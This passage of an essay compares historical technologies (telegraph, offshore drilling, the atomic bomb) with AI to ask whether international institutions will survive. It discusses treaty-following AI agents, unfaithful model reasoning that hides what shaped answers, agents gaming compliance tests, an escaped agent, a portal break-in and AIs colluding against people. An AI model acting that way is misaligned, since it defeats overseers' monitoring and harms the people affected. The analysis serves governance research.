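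After the First World War, governments tried to restore time for settling disputes before they led to war. Under the League of Nations Covenant, members had to submit a serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's council, then wait three months after the decision before going to war. The League replaced the great powers' customary conferences. The Hague convention is still in force, perhaps because a promise to mediate "as far as circumstances allow" is too vague to break easily.

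### The three-mile limit

For most of the nineteenth century, the leading naval powers held that a coastal state controlled the sea only up to three nautical miles from shore, and that anyone could fish beyond that. The limit is often associated with the range of a cannon, and it suited countries with large fleets. It was never universal. Norway claimed four miles and Spain six, and a conference in 1930 failed to agree on a figure.

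Oil companies began drilling in shallow water off Louisiana in the late 1930s. On 28 September 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States had jurisdiction over the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast. He left the water above it open to foreign ships. A second proclamation the same day announced zones for conserving fish, partly because Japanese boats had fished for Alaskan salmon before the war. Truman claimed the seabed resources when companies could hardly reach them. The first productive well out of sight of land was drilled two years later.

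Other governments copied him and went further. Mexico claimed its own shelf within about a month. Chile and Peru have deep water close to shore, so a claim to the shelf offered them little. In 1947 they instead claimed the sea itself out to 200 miles, mainly for the whales and fish. The United States objected to such claims, but its own example had made them much easier to defend.

In 1958, governments wrote coastal states' rights to the continental shelf into a treaty. These rights extended to where the water was 200 metres deep, or beyond that to wherever the seabed could be exploited. The rule would never go out of date, because improvements in drilling would move the boundary outward. Taken literally, it would eventually have let coastal states divide up the whole ocean floor.

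Fishing put pressure on the limit too. From the 1950s, factory trawlers could catch, process and freeze fish thousands of miles from home. In 1968 boats took about 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, and the stock then declined sharply. In 1960 a compromise on the width of the territorial sea and fishing zones failed by one vote at a conference in Geneva. Iceland widened its fishing limit in steps, from four miles in 1952 to 200 in 1975, and its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers that ignored the limit. Britain had a far stronger navy, but it backed down in 1976 after Iceland, which hosted an important NATO base, threatened to leave the alliance.

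The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and control of resources out to 200 nautical miles, compared with three under the old rule. The United States never joined, but it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary international law.

New technology gave governments a reason to claim more of the sea, but politics did much to determine who got it. The United States was the most powerful country in 1945, and few governments could have effectively opposed its claims. Decolonisation then created dozens of coastal states that had no say in setting the old limit and owned no distant-water fleets. Many of them would probably have challenged the limit even without offshore drilling.

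Panke and Petersohn's prediction fits well, since the three-mile limit was a precise number, its context was changing and its challengers came to outnumber its defenders. Percy and Sandholtz could answer that states replaced one number with two others. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rule died but the law of the sea adapted. The change took 37 years, during which fishermen and governments often couldn't be sure whose rules applied.

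### A pre-atomic charter

Fifty countries signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima 41 days later. The Charter banned the use of force and made the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but it contained nothing about a weapon that could destroy a city in one attack.

John Foster Dulles had advised the American delegation that helped write the UN Charter. As secretary of state, he told the American Bar Association in August 1953 that it was a "pre-atomic" charter and had in a sense been obsolete before it came into force. If the delegates had known about the bomb, he said in *U. S. Constitution and U. N. Charter* (Dulles, 1953), they would have made its provisions on disarmament far stronger. He had a practical purpose in saying so, because governments were due to consider in 1955 whether to hold a conference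 to review the Charter. The State Department's *Questions pertaining to the projected United Nations Charter review conference* records that his officials had been writing memoranda about the conference since at least March 1953.

Events in 1946 make his claim doubtful, because by then the delegates knew about the bomb. In January the General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy, which required no change to the Charter. In June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. Under this plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

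The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Under either sequence, one side would have had to give something up before it could be sure the other would do its part. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and he probably wouldn't have accepted foreign inspectors on any terms. Stronger wording in the Charter wouldn't have changed this, and the Soviet Union might not have signed if the negotiators had insisted on it in 1945.

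Amending the Charter later was hardly more promising. Scott (1954), in *Revision of the United Nations Charter*, noted that two-thirds of the members could propose an amendment over the objection of any great power, but all five permanent members of the Security Council had to ratify it. He expected a review conference in 1956 or 1957 and thought its amendments would be extremely unlikely to take effect. Few governments had made specific proposals, though Nicaragua had raised the problems of atomic energy. Scott saw more promise in separate agreements consistent with the Charter and in new interpretations of its text.

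The conference never took place, and governments did roughly what Scott had suggested. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects it to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, and the five that had them promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Members have since amended the Charter, for example to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15, but have never added anything about nuclear weapons.

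In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2026 there were nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit, since many countries never wanted the bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave in to pressure from one of the superpowers. The treaty's inspections had serious gaps. Iraq was a party to the treaty throughout its secret weapons programme, and inspectors grasped the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 governments agreed on a model for wider inspections.

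So Dulles was right about the text but too pessimistic about the institution. Still, the new arrangements did much less than Baruch had wanted, and the first of them took 12 years to set up. For much of that time, little except deterrence and the leaders' own caution kept the nuclear powers from nuclear war.

### The telegraph union

The telegraph made diplomacy faster and also led to one of the world's most durable organisations. In the early years, a telegram often stopped at the border, where one country's clerk wrote it out and handed it to a clerk from the next. Countries signed agreements to connect their lines, but 20 countries would need 190 agreements to cover every pair. In 1865, 20 European states met in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union, with common rules on equipment, prices and the handling of messages.

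In 1875 the members separated their treaty from its detailed regulations. Diplomats had to approve changes to the treaty, but officials from the telegraph administrations could revise the regulations at regular conferences. The treaty lasted until 1932, while the regulations changed repeatedly, including in 1885, when the officials added rules for the telephone.

Radio was harder, because one company stood to gain from keeping its network closed. Marconi's operators generally refused to exchange messages with ships that used a competitor's equipment. In 1906 governments negotiated a separate radio convention, which required coastal stations to accept messages from ships whatever equipment they used. In 1932 they combined the telegraph and radio conventions, and the union became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that several later bodies for radio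 and long-distance telephony gave up their functions to the ITU, which has outlasted them all.

She argues that such organisations have survived partly because they were first. Once countries have built their equipment around a standard, switching is expensive, and each new member makes the network more useful to the others. The ITU's work also affects the balance of power less than an alliance does. This probably explains more of its survival than its flexible procedures do, since flexible procedures are little use to members who want opposite things.

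The ITU survived both world wars as an organisation, but it couldn't keep the lines open. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables within hours of entering the war in August 1914. The ITU has also largely missed the internet, the most important communications network of the past 50 years. Engineers developed the internet's technical standards in other, mostly non-governmental bodies. When the ITU's members met in Dubai in 2012 to revise their telecommunications rules, 89 states signed the result and 55 did not, largely because of a dispute over whether governments should have more say over the internet. The ITU still allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, so it has adapted in some areas, while other bodies have displaced it on internet standards. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data list it simply as alive, so they don't show this partial displacement.

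### Speed, winners and amendment

| | Speed of the change | Who gained | How states could change the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation in 1914 | Decades for the technology, days for the crisis | Whichever side mobilised first | A new conference | The League displaced the old practice after the war |
| Three-mile limit | Decades | Most coastal states | Claims that others copied, then a treaty | The limit died and the law of the sea adapted |
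| UN Charter | Weeks | One state, then a few | Amendment with all five permanent members, or separate treaties | States added new institutions around an old text |
| Telegraph union | Decades | Nearly every member | Regular conferences of officials | It adapted, but lost the internet |

Whether institutions survived a new technology seems to have depended less on how fast it arrived than on whether people had time to respond before the damage was done. The atomic bomb arrived far faster than the telegraph and the railway, yet the UN Charter is still in force, while great-power mediation failed in 1914. Nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1945 and the first IAEA inspections, perhaps by luck, so governments had time to respond that they lacked in 1914.

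Who gained from each technology seems to matter more. States adapted the telegraph rules and maritime limits fairly well because most of them benefited, or expected to. The bomb gave an enormous advantage to one country and then to a few. Those few rejected any arrangement that would have taken it away, and eventually accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep it.

How hard a text was to amend mattered less than one might expect. The Charter was the hardest of these texts to change, and states worked around it. The three-mile limit had no amendment procedure, and governments changed it by disobeying it. The telegraph union's easy procedure helped with technical details but not with the internet, where its members disagreed about the purpose. But four cases can't establish a general rule, and a different four might lead to a different conclusion.

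### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The telegraph, the drilling rig and the atomic bomb changed what people could do, but none of them made decisions. A person still had to give the order, and that person could hesitate, lose a war or end up in court. When a telegram from Wilhelm reached Nicholas on 29 July 1914, for example, Nicholas cancelled the mobilisation, then decided the next day to go ahead.

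An AI system could have made the crisis of 1914 either safer or more dangerous. One that planned railway timetables might have produced an eastern deployment in an hour, leaving Moltke no excuse for refusing Wilhelm. One with authority to mobilise as soon as it detected Russian troop trains would have given nobody the chance to change their mind overnight. The historical cases are a reasonable guide to AI that only helps people plan, communicate or find oil, but they offer very little guidance on AI that acts in people's place.

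People also did all the work of repairing these institutions. The final conference on the law of the sea lasted from 1973 to 1982, and the sea changed little in that time, whereas AI could change several times during a conference of that length. AI might also speed up the conference by drafting compromises and predicting which ones would pass, in which case some of the negotiators would be using the technology they had met to regulate.

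The atomic bomb is the closest parallel of the four cases if AI gives a few states or companies a large advantage. But the IAEA was able to build its inspections around uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce and can be measured. Inspectors can similarly count the chips in a data centre, but a trained model is a file, and someone can take a copy without leaving a shortfall for inspectors to find.

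## Reasons to expect institutions to survive

Most optimism about today's institutions assumes that people will adapt them to AI, much as they revised the law of the sea and set up nuclear inspections. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that even if people stopped maintaining the law, advanced AIs might keep it going because they would need it themselves.

### Law that AIs need too

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Hanson compared living alongside vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree can get by without sharing the locals' values, but needs affordable goods and neighbours who won't rob them. Hanson thought people should want the same from robots. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

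His conclusion needs four premises:

1. Many advanced AIs exist, with different goals, and none is stronger than the rest combined.
2. They need law to trade and settle disputes without fighting.
3. The same law protects people's property.
4. An AI that attacked people's legal protection would weaken its own.

Hanson said little about why the last premise should be true. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to him, suggests that law holds when those with most of the power in a group will side with whoever is under attack. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to recruit a majority, and any AI it approached could report it. Even if the plot worked, it would show that majorities can rob minorities, and each plotter would have to worry about being in the next minority.

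Suppose AIs own 98% of everything and people own 2%. If the AIs seized people's share and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would be about 2% richer. But an AI would be worse off on average if the seizure raised its chance of losing everything by more than two percentage points.

Guive Assadi makes a modern version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He points out that Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American, yet the other 49 states don't take it. In the future he described in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), AIs do nearly all the work and people live off land and company shares. The law would have to change first, because AIs can't own anything today and so have no property to fear for. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, also supports giving AIs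 property and contract rights, so that repeated small trades would make peace worth more than violence to both sides, though it says these rights are "not a panacea".

But AIs could agree on a law that leaves people out. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people to hens, whose eggs a farmer can take without making his neighbours think he will rob them. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds to check who is trustworthy, which people couldn't do. And if a single AI came to dominate, it wouldn't need law at all.

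History gives this objection considerable support. Before the Civil War, American courts enforced contracts and property rights among white citizens while treating enslaved people as property. Slaveholders had little reason to fear losing their own rights, because everyone could see who was in which group. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recognises the danger of such a clear line, hopes that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would blur it, and recommends one legal system for everybody. People could set up a single legal system, but they have much less control over how varied AIs turn out to be.

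There is some reason to think AIs would want law, and weaker reason to think that law would protect people. Hanson's argument is also mainly about property, and AIs could respect every land title without caring whether human governments kept their arms treaties.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, partly because they expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them. A technology changes society mostly when organisations use it, and they take a long time to change their habits, training and rules. Factory owners needed decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them. If AI takes as long, courts and diplomats will have decades to adjust.

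Adoption figures from 2026 mostly fit this view. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census data discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it quadrupled in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Even among programmers, who adopted AI early, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

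Some organisations change much faster. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and few organisations know as much about AI. But an army that feared falling behind a rival might try to adopt it as quickly.

Slow diffusion also doesn't protect institutions when a few systems can do the damage. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal ran inside one company, so the number of Australian firms that had adopted AI made no difference. Likewise, a government could gain a military advantage long before its hospitals and tax offices change their software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for labour law or professional licensing than for arms control.

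Decades might also be too little time. Governments took 37 years to get from Truman's proclamation to the Convention on the Law of the Sea, about as long as factories took to make good use of electricity.

### Governing AGI through company law

If time is short, tested institutions have an advantage over ones that still have to be invented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on this argument in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Under his proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate safety and promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

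Bostrom thinks established property and company law may be more reliable than a scheme designed for AGI. Wide ownership of AI companies would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to defend the companies' rights, and give rival governments a reason to invest rather than race. The model could start immediately, because today's AI companies are already fairly close to it.

He also defends it as less unfair than the realistic alternatives. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who don't live in the United States. Even if every American had an equal stake, he estimates that the project would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still extremely unequal.

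The obvious threat is a host government that wants control of an AGI company. Bostrom accepts that AGI companies may be more tempting targets than weapons manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people. He suggests laws and treaties to protect investors, data centres in several countries, and a remote off switch that foreign governments could use together. Suppose nine countries hold keys, and the American data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending signed messages. It would then take six countries to shut the centres down.

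A government prepared to seize the company could also send engineers to remove the switch. It might never allow a switch at all, since its armed forces might depend on the same computers.

Property rights have sometimes held up against an American government at war. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do this, and he returned the mills. Foreign owners have had less protection. In 1918 the United States seized the American business of the German company Bayer and sold it, including the rights to the name "Aspirin", to a competitor. The rights of a Chinese fund with shares in an American AGI company would likewise be weakest during a conflict, when the fund needed them most.

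*Open global investment comparisons and critique* discusses the objection that even the United States may be unable to credibly promise not to interfere. Bostrom replies that investors still buy American bonds, which suggests that they trust the government to keep its financial commitments. But a default would immediately raise the government's borrowing costs, whereas seizing AGI might make the government much stronger. Shareholders therefore face the same commitment problem as a rival state does.

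A government can also put pressure on a company without taking it over. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) mentions the public dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Dario Amodei had asked the military not to use it for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Investors could keep all their shares while the government decided what the company's most powerful systems did. Existing law would probably slow a takeover and make it more embarrassing, which may be enough in ordinary times. Bostrom intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence.

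### Treaties that AI agents follow

AI might also help governments keep their promises. Lawyers have been developing the idea of law-following AI (O'Keefe, Winter et al., *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies this idea to international agreements. A treaty-following agent obeys its government's instructions but refuses actions that would violate a particular treaty.

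Suppose several states sign a treaty that bans their AI agents from attacking other members' electricity grids. They agree that their agents must follow its text, and each state builds its agents to do so. An officer then tells an agent to find out how much electricity a rival member's weapons factories use. The agent lists possible steps and checks each one against the treaty before acting. Reading published statistics is clearly allowed. Logging in to the grid's control system with a stolen password might count as an attack, so the agent has to interpret the treaty. If it concludes that logging in would violate the treaty, it refuses, even if the officer insists.

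Such an agent could partly replace the soldiers and officials who now restrain governments by refusing orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that these agents would also make new agreements possible, because a state could rely on how its rival's agents were built rather than on its rival's good intentions. They don't think the agents need to be legal persons, and would treat the agents' acts as acts of the state that deployed them, which would avoid some arguments about attribution. But they leave out agents run by private companies, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

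Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the interpretation step as a loop in which the model reasons about the treaty before it acts. Osmond and Jego doubt that this step would control what the model does, because the model can produce a convincing legal analysis and then take the forbidden action anyway. Here too they prefer access controls, such as keeping the agent out of foreign control systems.

Some experimental evidence supports their argument. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. An inspector who read only the reasoning would often have missed what influenced the answer.

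Still, access controls aren't enough. A rule can block a network address, but it takes judgement to decide whether a permitted search for maps of power stations is economic research or preparation for an attack. It is probably sensible to use hard limits for clear violations and the model's judgement for doubtful cases, with people reviewing a sample. Even a small error rate would matter. An agent that faced a million doubtful cases a day and wrongly went ahead in one of every 10,000 would commit 100 violations a day.

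### Who chooses the interpretation?

Competent lawyers can read the same treaty in context and in light of its purpose, as the Vienna Convention requires, and still disagree. In the electricity example, one government might say that stealing a password is spying, which the treaty permits, while another calls it the first stage of an attack. If each government trained its own agents, it could train them to prefer the interpretation that suited it, and both sets of agents would then follow the treaty as their own government read it.

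Maas and Olasunkanmi consider writing special rules of interpretation into treaties and setting up tribunals to apply them. A tribunal takes months to rule and an AI agent may need an answer in seconds, but the tribunal could rule on several hundred test cases in advance. The parties could then check that each other's agents gave the same answers. This would settle common disputes but not unexpected ones, and a government could still train its agents just to pass the tests. The parties might instead share one model that interprets the treaty for everyone. They would have to agree on who trains and updates it, and whoever did this would have more influence over the treaty than most diplomats.

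All this assumes that a government uses only the agents it has shown to other governments. It could keep a second set that follows no treaty.

### Checking agreements about AI

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that a few years of research could probably produce AI systems as capable as those of 2024 that refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing the same for much more capable systems might be extremely difficult. Among the ways they surveyed to check limits on AI development itself, they preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and such data centres may be hard to find.

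| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Declared chips haven't left their data centre | Inspectors need access, and smuggled chips escape the count |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Workload checks | A data centre hasn't done a banned training run | The checks may expose secrets, and small sites can train a model together |
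| Limits on connections | A group of chips can answer users but can't efficiently join a large training run | Inspectors need access, and new training methods may need less data exchange |
| Model evaluations | What a model can do | Testing methods are immature, and the tested model may not be the one in use |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything that insiders know | Fewer people know when AI does more of the work |

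Location signals rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

Workload checks account for how a data centre uses its chips. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it can prove that it used 7 million of them for permitted work, the remaining 200,000 are far too few for a banned training run that needs 5 million. But 25 such centres could pool their unaccounted hours to do the run, and 13 would be enough if better algorithms halved the computing power needed. Inspectors could confirm the records by repeating part of the work, which requires a computer that both governments trust not to leak their secrets.

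Limits on training may also fail if companies improve their models mainly after the initial training, or by giving them more computing time to answer. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements might eventually have to cover these methods too.

They judged that most of the methods still needed years of research. But inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and giving them more access can often make up for missing technology. They therefore considered verification feasible even at short notice if governments wanted it badly enough.

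### AI diplomacy in 2026

Governments in 2026 wanted to talk about AI but were far from accepting inspectors. In February the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) reports that the panel first met on 3 March, and warns that such bodies lose authority if they can't balance scientific independence with political support. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the report's warning that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, "it may be too late to act on it".

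The panel can inform governments but can't bind them. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) was still recommending that diplomats use the panel's findings to plan their next meeting.

Governments' interest in AI grew quickly, though. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 the year before. Twenty countries and the European Union also issued a joint statement that month, but such statements aren't binding.

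On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers never intended to negotiate rules there. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. He also suggested comparable safety assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). At the close he said, more cautiously, that the summit called on governments to "begin discussions". dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron wanted countries to make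 acceptance of its principles a condition of access to their markets. That could give the principles some force, because even a company whose government rejects them may want European customers.

In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The reported understanding on military AI from that month's Shenzhen meeting was not written down.

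An incident channel is modest but useful. If an American AI agent escaped and entered a Chinese military network, Washington could at least tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing might not believe the message, and the channel places no limits on what either country builds.

By the end of the year, states had adapted mainly by setting up forums for discussion. The companies' White House accord focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Satellite operators had made more progress with machine-to-machine coordination, probably because none of them wants a collision.

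### Does major change need a crisis?

Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He expects AI to be especially hard to govern because it is developing quickly and governments don't agree on what the problem is.

Chesterman's examples are all security bodies or the products of world wars. The telegraph union began in peacetime because its members wanted their messages to cross borders. Chesterman himself mentions the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases that destroy the ozone layer, as a case of swift action. It came only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The hole frightened people, but governments acted before the worst harm, helped by the prospect of substitutes for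 the gases. A government that wants the most capable AI system would have no such substitute if it accepted limits.

A near miss is sometimes enough to prompt reform. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended without a nuclear war, and by the following August the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Even a disaster doesn't guarantee reform, though. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing virus samples for later.

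So the claim is too strong as a general law, but plausible for agreements that would restrain the most powerful states. The AI incidents of 2026 also fit it on a small scale, since limited harm led to a limited response. Gill says they prompted the Bridgetown summit, and the Medicare break-in led Australia to announce a regulator.

Waiting for a bigger crisis would be dangerous, since governments might react by racing harder, or the damage might be permanent. Even if a crisis created the political will that Scher and Thiergart say verification needs, tamper-resistant chips or a data centre that both sides trust would still take years to develop. Someone would have to start on them before most governments were ready to use them.
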